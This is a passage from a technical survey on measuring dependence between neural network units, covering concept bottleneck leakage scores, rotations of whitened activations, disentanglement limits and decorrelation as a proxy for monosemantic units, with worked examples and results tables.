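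To limit computation, Marshall and Kirchner kept fewer than 8,000 dimensions of each layer and calculated at most 1,000 principal components. These components come from the covariance matrix, which contains only variances and pairwise covariances. The three copies have only one component with any variance, so the measure detects their redundancy. The exclusive-or has three components with equal variance, as three independent units do, so the measure cannot distinguish the two cases.

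Binary intrinsic dimension appears to capture dependence beyond pairs of units. Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data*, treat a unit as on if its activation is positive and, for every pair of inputs, count the units whose on/off states differ. They then estimate how many independent bits would produce a similar distribution of these counts. Computation grows linearly with the number of units and quadratically with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for very large layers. One test used 2,500 samples of a million artificial bits each.

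They also applied the method to Pythia, a language model, treating the activations at all tokens of a text as one string of bits. In the last layer, the dimension per bit kept falling as the text got longer, which indicates dependence between distant tokens. When they joined two unrelated passages of 150 tokens, the decline stopped at the boundary, so the measure responds to something real in the text. Its exact values are less certain, because two other estimators gave much steeper declines.

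However, most of this dependence may be detectable from pairs of units. If every unit is on half the time, the average distance between two inputs is half the number of units, whatever the correlations, and the variance of the distance depends only on the squared phi of each pair. Fitting Acevedo and colleagues' formula to that mean and variance gives a dimension per unit of about 1/√S. Here S is the sum of a unit's squared phi with every unit, including itself, averaged over all units.

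We can check this against Acevedo and colleagues' artificial bits, which form chains. Neighboring bits have a correlation of magnitude 0.46, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, so S is 1.54 and the predicted dimension is 0.805 per bit. They measured dimensions between 0.8046 and 0.8050 per bit. By the same formula, a large collection of separate exclusive-or triples would have a dimension of 3 per triple, although each triple has only 2 free bits. This calculation does not cover units with unequal base rates or small sets of units, where rare short distances could reveal more.

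### Decomposing trained networks

Ehrlich and colleagues applied partial information decomposition to all the units in a layer at once, which limited them to small layers. For larger layers, they sampled units or combined units into groups. They trained image classifiers whose activations can take only a few values, because in an ordinary network with continuous activations, a layer usually determines its input exactly. The true mutual information is then either infinite or constant, and is uninformative about the representation.

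They summarize the decomposition as representational complexity, the average number of units one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the class. It fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. This suggests that training makes information about the class available from smaller groups of units. However, the values are not literal counts of units. Exclusive-or has a complexity of about 1.4, even though predicting its target at all requires both units, because the shared part can be negative under the shared-exclusions measure.

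Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on two tasks that required known kinds of information: copying one of two input bits, and calculating the exclusive-or of both. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. Nanda and colleagues found that dropout made almost no difference to how many units a probe could do without, but they used much larger networks and a different measure, so the two results do not directly conflict.

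Recent studies of language models have mostly returned to measuring small groups of units. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It scores each group of three heads by how far their joint information exceeds the sum of the pairwise values. On this scale, the exclusive-or would score +1 bit and the three copies −1 bit. Every triple it measured had a negative score, which the paper interprets as redundancy.

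The estimates may be flawed. In the first layer of one model, the pairwise values were nearly all 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. A plug-in estimate gives exactly this value for any two units whose activations never repeat in 500 inputs, even if the units are independent. If the study used 500 inputs, the estimates had reached their maximum, and every triple would look like three copies of one unit and have a negative score.

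In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token as models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families each wrote a 100-token answer. For every pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the two current values give about the next two. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of heads, which is feasible, but this method does not measure dependence that appears only when three or more heads are considered together.

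Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while heads in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Disabling the most synergistic heads also changed the models' output more than disabling heads in random order. But these heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so the larger effect could be due to their depth rather than their synergy. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control, because Amjad and colleagues' results reversed when they compared units within a layer instead of across layers.

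The definition of the shared part may matter even more. Riedl and Rosas report that this study set shared information to the smaller of the amounts each head provides on its own. Suppose two heads are unrelated, and each one's current value gives 1 bit about its own next value and none about the other's. This rule gives them 1 bit of shared and 1 bit of synergistic information about the next pair of values, as in the first row of the table of definitions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues divide these parts further according to how the information persists over time, so the effect on their ranking is hard to predict. Running the same analysis on simulated heads that change slowly but never interact would show how much synergy it reports for them.

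## Telling correlated concepts from entangled units

On the 100 photographs, a unit that accurately detects wings and one that accurately detects beaks have 0.53 bits of mutual information only because the wing and beak labels do. Someone who saw only the activations could not tell this pair from two units that had each learned a mixture of wings and beaks.

Zero mutual information would be the wrong standard for these units. The two labels agree on 90 photographs, while two independent units with base rates of 0.5 would agree on only about 50. At least one of the two would therefore have to be wrong on some 40 photographs. The right standard is the mutual information of the labels, and the quantity to look at is how far the units exceed it:

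excess mutual information = I(unit A; unit B) − I(label A; label B).

Both terms have to come from the same inputs. If the units and labels are all binary, the sampling bias is about the same in each term and largely cancels.

*Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* (2014) addresses a version of this problem in computer vision. A model trained to detect one visual attribute may instead learn another that often accompanies it in the training images. To counter this, Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman trained detectors for many attributes together, encouraging related attributes to share image features and unrelated ones to compete for them. This changes which features each detector relies on, but it does not require the detectors' outputs to be uncorrelated.

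### Models with named units

Calculating the excess requires knowing which concept each unit stands for. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers decide this in advance. The model first uses the input to predict named yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings. It then predicts the answer, such as the species, from those concepts. A person can correct a wrong concept, which is called an intervention, and the model recalculates its answer.

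One way to train such a model is independent training, in which one stage learns to predict the concepts and the final stage separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Another is joint training, in which both stages learn together and a weight sets how much accurate concepts count relative to accurate answers. The concept units usually output a graded value, such as a probability, and joint training can push other useful information into that value, which is called leakage.

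*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. During training, the tumor-grade unit may come to encode signs of spread as well. A clinician who corrects the grade will then overwrite this information too, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

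They distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a unit has more information about the answer than its label does. In interconcept leakage, two units have more mutual information than their labels do. Leakage was worse when training gave little weight to the concepts. It also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some concepts from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the final stage was too simple to represent the true rule.

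Concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage can have one cause, because two units that both contain hidden information about the answer also share it with each other. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the two kinds of leakage rose together across the concepts of a news classifier. Adding a training penalty for concepts-task leakage alone also reduced interconcept leakage. So excess shared information between the wing unit and the beak unit does not prove that either responds to the other's concept, since both may respond to birds.

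### A score that can miss leakage

To compare pairs with different base rates, Parisini and colleagues divide each mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies before subtracting. They then replace negative results with zero:

score = max(0, I(unit A; unit B) / √(H(unit A) H(unit B)) − I(label A; label B) / √(H(label A) H(label B))).

A model's interconcept leakage score is the average over all pairs of concepts.

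Suppose two labels are each on for half of the inputs and agree on 80% of them, so they share 0.28 bits of mutual information. Each label has a unit that matches it on 95% of inputs. If the units make mistakes only where the labels disagree, and never both on the same input, every mistake turns a disagreement into an agreement. The units then agree on 90% of inputs and share 0.53 bits, 0.25 bits more than the labels do.

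If each unit instead makes its mistakes independently at random, the two agree on only 74% of inputs and share 0.18 bits of mutual information. This is less than the labels share, so the difference is negative and the score is zero.

Random mistakes can also hide leakage, so an excess of zero doesn't rule it out. If we flip a random 6.7% of each unit's values in the first pair, the units agree on 80% of inputs again and the excess disappears. But they are now only 89% accurate, and some of their mistakes still depend on the other concept.

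*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines interconcept leakage slightly differently, comparing a unit with the other concept's label instead of the other concept's unit. Under this definition, the first pair has an excess of 0.11 bits, but random mistakes lower this value too.

A better check is to hold the unit's own label constant and calculate how much information the unit still provides about the other label. This conditional mutual information is zero if the unit's mistakes are unrelated to the other concept, however many mistakes it makes.

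| Mistakes | Agreement of the units | Mutual information of the units (bits) | Score | Information about the other label, given its own (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% each, only where the labels disagree | 90% | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 5% each, at random | 74% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% where the labels disagree, then random flips | 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.05 |

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use a conditional measure of this kind to estimate concepts-task leakage. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and the predicted concepts. They estimate the leaked information as the amount by which the second classifier's log-loss is lower than the first's. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates followed the true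 trend in nearly all settings, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

### Predicting what interventions do

Parisini and colleagues tested their scores against the effect of interventions. They replaced every predicted concept with its true label and compared the model's accuracy with that of a final stage trained on the true labels. A large shortfall suggests that the model relied on information the labels do not contain.

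Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this problem. Two of their models, trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, predicted the concepts and the answers with perfect accuracy to three decimal places. But when given the true concepts, one had no shortfall and the other fell short by 67 percentage points.

They then trained dozens of models on each dataset, varying the weight on the concepts, and correlated the shortfall with three scores. One of these, an earlier measure called the oracle impurity score, uses small networks to predict each concept label from the units of the other concepts and compares the results with predictions from the true labels.

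| Dataset | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table, weakly correlated labels | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Artificial table, strongly correlated labels | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, uncorrelated labels | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated labels | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Three-dimensional shapes, uncorrelated labels | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
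| Three-dimensional shapes, correlated labels | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues conclude that both their scores systematically outperform oracle impurity. Concepts-task leakage did, but oracle impurity slightly outperformed interconcept leakage on three of the eight datasets. The interconcept correlations were statistically significant on five of the eight. All three scores also did worse when the labels were more strongly correlated, which is when a label baseline is most needed.

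A stronger objection to oracle impurity is that the score was well above zero even for models that Parisini and colleagues consider free of leakage, and about as high as for some leaky ones. One likely reason is that the score rises whether a unit predicts another concept better or worse than its label does. The score also varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model.

The niche impurity score, which tests whether groups of other units can jointly predict a concept, did worse. It was high for the supposedly clean models and appeared to fall as leakage rose.

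Oracle impurity can still be useful for ranking models. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several kinds of model by how much information their units contained about properties outside the concept list. That measure's rank correlation with oracle impurity was between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets.

The label baseline is harder to use for concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Estimates of mutual information have different biases for vectors and for binary labels, so subtracting one from the other is unreliable. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared these models only with one another. Giving the concepts more weight in training made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the others.

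### What a threshold removes

A unit's exact output value can carry leaked information that thresholding removes. For example, the same two labels, which agree on 80% of inputs, could be wings and beak, and the wing unit could output 0.9 for wings with a beak, 0.6 for wings alone, 0.4 for a beak alone and 0.1 for neither. Thresholding at 0.5 reproduces the wings label, but the exact value identifies both labels. A beak unit built the same way would share all 1.72 bits with the wing unit. The interconcept score is 0.72 before thresholding and zero after. Moreau and colleagues use a variant that divides the whole difference by the units' entropies, which would give 0.84 before thresholding.

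Thresholding units only to compare them does not change the network, so the next layer still receives their exact values. To keep leaked information from reaching the answer, the threshold must be inside the model, before the final stage. Almudévar and colleagues compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a variant that has such a threshold, using pictures of objects. In both models, the concept units removed about 28% of the uncertainty about a relevant property that was not on the concept list. The ordinary model identified the object's shape with 99.9% accuracy, and the variant with 24.2%. The variant's units still contained the information, but the threshold kept it from reaching the answer.

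Thresholding does not remove mistakes in the yes-or-no value itself, as in the pair that agrees on 90% of inputs. Researchers disagree about whether to expect this kind of leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that "hard" models, by construction, cannot leak. According to Makonnen and colleagues, Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that hard concepts do leak, though less than graded ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. For Parisini and colleagues, a hard model has binary concepts and independent training, so its final stage never learns to use the concept units' mistakes. Binary concepts alone do not guarantee that the final stage ignores those mistakes. If each of the bird dataset's 112 binary attribute units were wrong on 5% of inputs, the pattern of mistakes could carry up to 32 bits, while identifying one of the 200 species takes fewer than 8. Joint training could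 use some of this capacity.

Independent training removes the incentive to leak, but a unit's mistakes can still be related to other concepts. A wing detector may miss wings more often when there is no beak, because most of the winged things in its training data were birds. Such a unit is entangled even if the final stage never uses that relationship. The near-zero scores that Parisini and colleagues found for hard models don't rule this out, since random mistakes can bring the score to zero. The shortfall under interventions can't rule it out either, because a successfully trained hard model has no shortfall by definition.

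### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often worth having, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If a model has to recognize reptiles and "scales" is not on the list, it must get the missing information from the image another way or be less accurate.

In this view, leakage is benign if the model's representation contains the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept is in the part that an intervention replaces. To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers when every concept has its true value.

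One test used a bird classifier with only 22 named concepts and 500 extra units that had no assigned meaning. With the penalty, it reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, and the model with the extra units was also more accurate when a person corrected its concepts.

The model with the penalty also used the named concepts in a similar way to the independent model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5, while the leaky model without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

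These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct. They don't show that the named concepts explain the model's answers, because the gain of 26 percentage points depends on information from the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and be less accurate. The paper also concedes that, without the penalty, some leaky models barely respond to interventions, and that the second condition is hard to enforce directly. The claim that the penalty still encourages this condition is a hypothesis based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

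When a model stores the extra information in separate units, as in the bird classifier, the wing and beak units can still match their labels and have no excess mutual information. In the cancer example, the tumor-grade unit holds the extra information, which makes the unit's name misleading. Accuracy is a good reason to give a model somewhere to put this information, but a weaker reason to accept it in the named units.

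### Replacing a model's values with its own answers

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) tests concept bottleneck models on tasks with known rules. In one task, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types using concepts such as foot shape. Correcting all the concepts raised a standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% when the concepts were those in the true rule, but lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% when CLIP supplied the concept labels for training.

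To find out why, they replaced the concept values with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changes no answer, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model had been using something else in the values. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots whose concepts they replaced:

| Source of the concepts | Own answers, rounded | True labels |
|---|---|---|
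| The true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| A list drawn up from a limited sample | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labeled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| A list written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words selected by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

In the last three rows, using the model's own answers caused most or all of the loss that using the true labels caused. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage. The comparison with the first two rows is not exact, because the last three use a different version of the model, in which an intervention sets a concept's score to a fixed high or low value. Some of the loss could come from unusual combinations of these values.

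A similar contrast appeared in real images. On skin lesions, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians supplied the labels, but lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% with automated labels. On photographs of 25 bird species, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% with human labels and fell from 84.8% to 44.5% with automated ones, though the bird results come from a single run.

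An energy-based model, which rates how well concepts and answers fit together, also scored zero in the benchmark. On the list drawn up from a limited sample, its interconcept leakage score was 0.000, compared with 0.012 for the standard model. But the energy-based model predicts the answer directly from the image until someone intervenes, so its low leakage score doesn't show how it reached the answer.

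Leaked information can also be present but largely unused. In concept embedding models trained on the same list, a probe could recover a foot shape that the list did not cover with about 99% accuracy, but the models' final stages made little use of it.

### Where the labels come from

The label baseline needs annotations of both concepts on the same inputs, and few datasets have them. A task with 100 concepts needs 100 annotations per input. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used the same collection of bird photographs. The annotations in that collection contain errors, and some are missing because the relevant part of the bird is not visible.

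Annotation errors can lower or raise the baseline, which is the mutual information between the recorded labels. Suppose two units detect their concepts perfectly and the true concepts share 0.28 bits, but annotators make independent random mistakes on 5% of inputs for each label. The recorded labels then share only 0.18 bits, so the units seem to share 0.10 bits more than they should. Other errors raise the baseline and can hide real leakage. For example, an annotator who recognizes a bird may record a beak without seeing one, which makes the labels more dependent.

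Automated labels are cheaper, but they can have the same faults as the network under test. Moreau and colleagues, for example, used a version of CLIP to label images and then tested models built on CLIP. If the labeler and the tested model confuse two concepts in the same way, the confusion becomes part of the baseline and the excess disappears.

Most units in an ordinary network have no assigned concept. A researcher can search the available labels for the closest match to each unit. If none fits, the researcher has no baseline to subtract, and the mutual information between two such units could come from the inputs, the network or both.

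## Whether independent units are meaningful

When no label fits a unit, finding that it shares no information with another unit does not show that it represents a concept of its own. The same inputs usually have many codes whose units are independent, and most of these codes match nothing that a person would name.

### Codes with identical statistics

Suppose that half of the photographs in a large collection show an indoor scene, half show a person, and the two properties are independent. Call these concepts A and B. Their exclusive-or, A xor B, groups empty rooms with people outdoors. Two units can record both concepts without loss in three ways:

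| Units | Mutual information (bits) | How to recover the missing concept |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | Nothing is missing |
| A and A xor B | 0 | B is on when the units differ |
| B and A xor B | 0 | A is on when the units differ |

Each of the 24 lossless assignments that Barlow considered for his relay is one of these three codes, or a version of one with units swapped or inverted. When the four input patterns are equally common, all 24 produce independent outputs.

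Only the first code has a unit for each concept, and we cannot tell from the activations which code we have. All three codes have the same base rates, phi and total correlation.

The number of codes grows quickly with the number of concepts. With three independent, balanced concepts, there are 28 lossless codes in which each unit is either a concept or an exclusive-or of concepts. All three units are concepts in only one of these codes, and none are in three of them, such as A xor B, A xor C and A xor B xor C. If the units can be any yes-or-no functions of the concepts, there are 840 lossless codes. The three units are jointly independent in all of them, so measuring dependence among larger groups of units does not help tell the codes apart.

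An exclusive-or can be meaningful. In a stairwell with a switch at each end, the lamp can be wired to be on exactly when the switches are in different positions. Any two of the upper switch, the lower switch and the lamp determine the third, and people have words for all three. The table of frequencies is the same as for the photographs, but the two cases differ in which attributes people have a use for, and that information has to come from outside the activations.

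### Why rare concepts are easier to find

Correlation and mutual information fail to detect the scrambled codes only because the concepts are balanced. Suppose that A and B are still independent but each is on for 10% of inputs. A xor B equals A whenever B is off, so A and A xor B agree on 90% of inputs. They have a phi of 0.62 and 0.21 bits of mutual information, while A and B still have no mutual information.

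| Base rate of A and of B | Phi of A and A xor B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 |

If A and B are independent, with base rates p and q, the covariance of A and A xor B is p(1 − p)(1 − 2q). This is zero only if B is balanced (q = 1/2) or A never varies. So if neither concept is balanced, the only lossless two-unit code with independent units is the one that gives each concept its own unit. This is an argument for looking at rarely active units, such as sparse autoencoder latents.

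The argument has three conditions, and real networks can break all of them. First, if even one concept is present in half the inputs, independent units can still mix concepts. Suppose 1% of photographs show a dog, and half are indoors whether or not they show a dog. A "dog" unit is then independent of a "dog xor indoors" unit. The mixing has little effect in this case, because the second unit still has a phi of 0.98 with the indoors label and differs from it only on photographs of dogs.

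Second, the concepts have to be independent. In the original 100 photographs, the wings and beak labels share 0.53 bits of information, while wings and the "odd photograph" attribute share none. A search for the most independent code would therefore reject a code with one unit for wings and another for beaks.

The remaining condition is that the code loses no information. A layer with fewer units than concepts can violate this condition by merging concepts. If A, B, C and D are independent, a unit for "A or B" and a unit for "C or D" are also independent, however rare the concepts are, yet each unit entangles two concepts.

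### Rotating uncorrelated activations

Continuous activations have the same problem. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives every unit a mean of zero and a variance of 1 and makes every pair uncorrelated. Its result is not unique, because rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened. For example, rotating two whitened units x and y by 45 degrees gives (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The covariance of these mixtures is half the difference between the variances of x and y, which is zero because both variances are 1.

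Mutual information can sometimes detect mixing that correlation misses. If x and y are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, exactly one of the two mixtures is zero in every case, so the mixtures share 1 bit even though they are uncorrelated. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to undo linear mixing. It fails if x and y are normally distributed, because their rotated mixtures are independent at every angle.

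Bau and colleagues tested two explanations of interpretable units by randomly rotating AlexNet's channels. The first is that most directions in a layer correspond to some concept, so individual units are not special. The second is that training finds special directions and aligns them with units. The rotation removed 80% of the matched concepts, which supports the second explanation. When they rotated the layer gradually, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant loss of matched concepts in both of the networks it tested.

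However, the channels in this experiment were not whitened, so the rotation changed the correlations between them as well as their match with concepts. A cleaner test would whiten the layer first and then compare several rotations, which would all keep the correlations at zero.

Bau and colleagues also found that AlexNet matched far fewer concepts when they trained it with batch normalization, although its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggested that batch normalization "whitens" the activations and so lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) points out that batch normalization standardizes each unit but, unlike whitening, does not decorrelate units from each other. It reports relatively strong correlations between units after a batch normalization layer. The drop in matched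 concepts is therefore not evidence about the effect of decorrelation.

### Using labels to choose the rotation

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to choose among the rotations. Their concept whitening module replaces one batch normalization layer in an image classifier. It whitens the layer's activations and then rotates them so that images of each concept have high values on the axis assigned to that concept. The concept images were crops of labeled objects from a separate dataset. During training, the network learned to classify scenes, and after every 20 batches the module adjusted the rotation to fit the concept images.

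In four networks already trained to classify scenes, one further pass over the training data with the new module changed accuracy only slightly, by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points.

They reported two kinds of evidence that the module separates concepts. The first was the cosine similarity between activations for images of different concepts, divided by the similarity for images of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. But rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so a random rotation would give the same ratio as one chosen with labels. The improvement therefore comes from the whitening and the retraining.

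The second kind of evidence does depend on the rotation. They tested how well each axis ranked images of its own concept above images of the other 79 concepts in their collection. For the 14 concepts they tried, the axes generally did better than the best single channel of an ordinary network and the directions that two earlier methods had found in such networks.

Even with labels, an axis does not always represent the concept it is named after. When the module was in the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or gray objects on a blue background. With the module in deeper layers, a picture of a sunset ranked higher on that axis, perhaps because the network used sky to detect airplanes. The labels also do not determine how the layer's other axes are oriented within the remaining space, although those axes are uncorrelated with each other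 and with the named ones.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement when concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" occur together. If two labels have a correlation of 0.8, as wings and beak do, no pair of uncorrelated axes can match them with an average correlation above 0.89. At that maximum, both axes match their own labels equally well, but each also has a correlation of 0.45 with the other label, so decorrelating the axes has made each one mix the two concepts. Chen and colleagues suggest letting axes within a group of related concepts correlate and decorrelating only the groups.

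### What unlabeled inputs cannot settle

A representation is called disentangled if changing one underlying factor of the input, such as the position of an object, changes only one unit. Researchers have long hoped to learn disentangled representations without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabeled inputs alone.

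Their theorem shows that, for any two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many reversible functions mix every factor into every output but leave the joint distribution unchanged. The original factors and their mixtures can therefore generate identical collections of images. A method given only the images cannot determine which set of factors produced them, so if its units match one set, they are entangled with respect to the other.

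One such function converts each factor to a standard normal variable, rotates these variables, and converts each result back to the original distribution. For example, suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have values of 0.9 and 0.5. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the function turns them into 0.82 and 0.18. Lowering only the first factor to 0.8 changes both outputs, to 0.72 and 0.28. Over many inputs, though, the outputs are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even a perfect estimate of mutual information would not detect the mixing. Unlike rotation alone, this function also works for factors that are not normally distributed.

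Under the theorem, a method can still succeed in practice, but only if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To see how well existing assumptions work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. All the models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of averages, add random noise to them, and reconstruct the image from the noisy values. The six methods change the training objective to try to make the noisy values independent, and two of them penalize total correlation directly.

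Larger penalties generally reduced total correlation among the noisy values, as intended. But researchers normally use the averages, without the noise, as the representation, and total correlation among the averages generally rose with the penalty in all but one of the methods plotted. Average mutual information between units followed largely the same pattern. The total correlations came from fitted normal distributions, which reflect only linear correlation, so they could not have detected an exclusive-or.

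The penalties also did not reliably produce disentangled models. The random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify the good models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other datasets. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) gives a reason to expect this, since independence is a property of the representation alone, while disentanglement also concerns its relation to the data. For example, ten units that output independent coin flips have a total correlation of zero but carry no information about the data.

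Rewarding independence can work well under suitable assumptions. In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) trained eight artificial neurons on small images in which each of eight horizontal bars appeared independently half the time. The training objective was to maximize each neuron's unique information about the image, relative to the other neurons' outputs. Across 300 training runs, almost all the neurons learned to detect a single bar, different from those the other neurons detected.

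This may seem surprising, because scrambled codes are just as independent when the concepts are balanced. The likely explanation is that these neurons cannot compute an exclusive-or. A neuron is more likely to be on than off when a weighted sum of the pixels is positive, and no weighted sum is positive exactly when one of two bars is present but not both. The neurons' design therefore excluded the scrambled codes before training began. A deep network can compute an exclusive-or, so the result does not carry over to its units.

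### Decorrelation as a sign of single meanings

Language model researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a polysemantic unit as one that responds to different, often unrelated concepts. Checking units one by one for monosemanticity is slow, and *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes decorrelation as a faster proxy. The paper responds to other researchers' claim that models perform better when training reduces monosemanticity.

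Yan and colleagues measured decorrelation as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's activations for different inputs. They found that it increased when they trained Llama-2-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a language model to favor the better of two answers. They then added a penalty that pushes the correlation matrix of the activations toward the identity matrix, and trained three models on three tasks. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the scores are the percentages that met its criteria:

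| Model | Task | DPO | DPO with a sparsity penalty | DPO with the decorrelation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Reframing negative thoughts | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Reframing negative thoughts | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
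| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reframing negative thoughts | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

The decorrelation penalty beat plain DPO in all nine comparisons and beat the sparsity penalty in eight. The gains were smallest for Llama-3, averaging 3.8 points, and performance depended heavily on which layer received the penalty. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty helps preference training on these tasks, at least for models of this size.

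The evidence that decorrelation makes units monosemantic is much weaker. Yan and colleagues justify using it as a proxy for monosemanticity with a linear model in which a matrix W converts concepts into unit activations. If each unit responds to one concept, WᵀW is diagonal and the activations are decorrelated. The proxy is valid only if the converse also holds, but decorrelated units can each respond to several concepts. Rotating the units by a matrix Q replaces W with QW, which leaves WᵀW unchanged because QᵀQ is the identity. With two concepts and a rotation of 45 degrees, both units respond equally strongly to both concepts and still get a perfect score on the proxy.

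The measurement in Llama has the same limitation, because cosine similarity compares inputs rather than units and does not change when the layer is rotated. Training with the penalty could still affect individual units indirectly, since Llama's gates multiply these activations one unit at a time, and the result depends on the original axes. Showing such an effect would require testing the units themselves.

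Yan and colleagues offer two such tests. With the decorrelation penalty, the variance across a layer's units was higher in the deeper layers, which they interpret as a sign that fewer units are active for each input. They also listed the words most associated with prominent units. In the last layer of the model trained on toxic text, these included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". The list is suggestive, but it covers only models trained with the penalty, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty made a difference. A more direct test would be to score units against concept labels in models trained with and without the penalty.

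### Scoring units against labels the network never saw

Ali and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize classes, such as bird species, and only afterwards checked whether its thresholded units matched human labels for attributes. To encourage such matches, they trained a small decision tree on the same units, pushed the network's predictions toward the tree's, and added a penalty that favors sparse activations.

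Their score is based on F1, which for two binary attributes is 2r/(p + q), where p and q are the base rates and r is the fraction of inputs with both on. For each human label, they found the learned attribute with the highest F1 and averaged these values. They did the same in the other direction, finding the best label for each learned attribute. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

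| Dataset | Human labels | Plain network | With the sparsity penalty | With the penalty and the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs (CUB) | 312 | 40.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| aYahoo objects | 64 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
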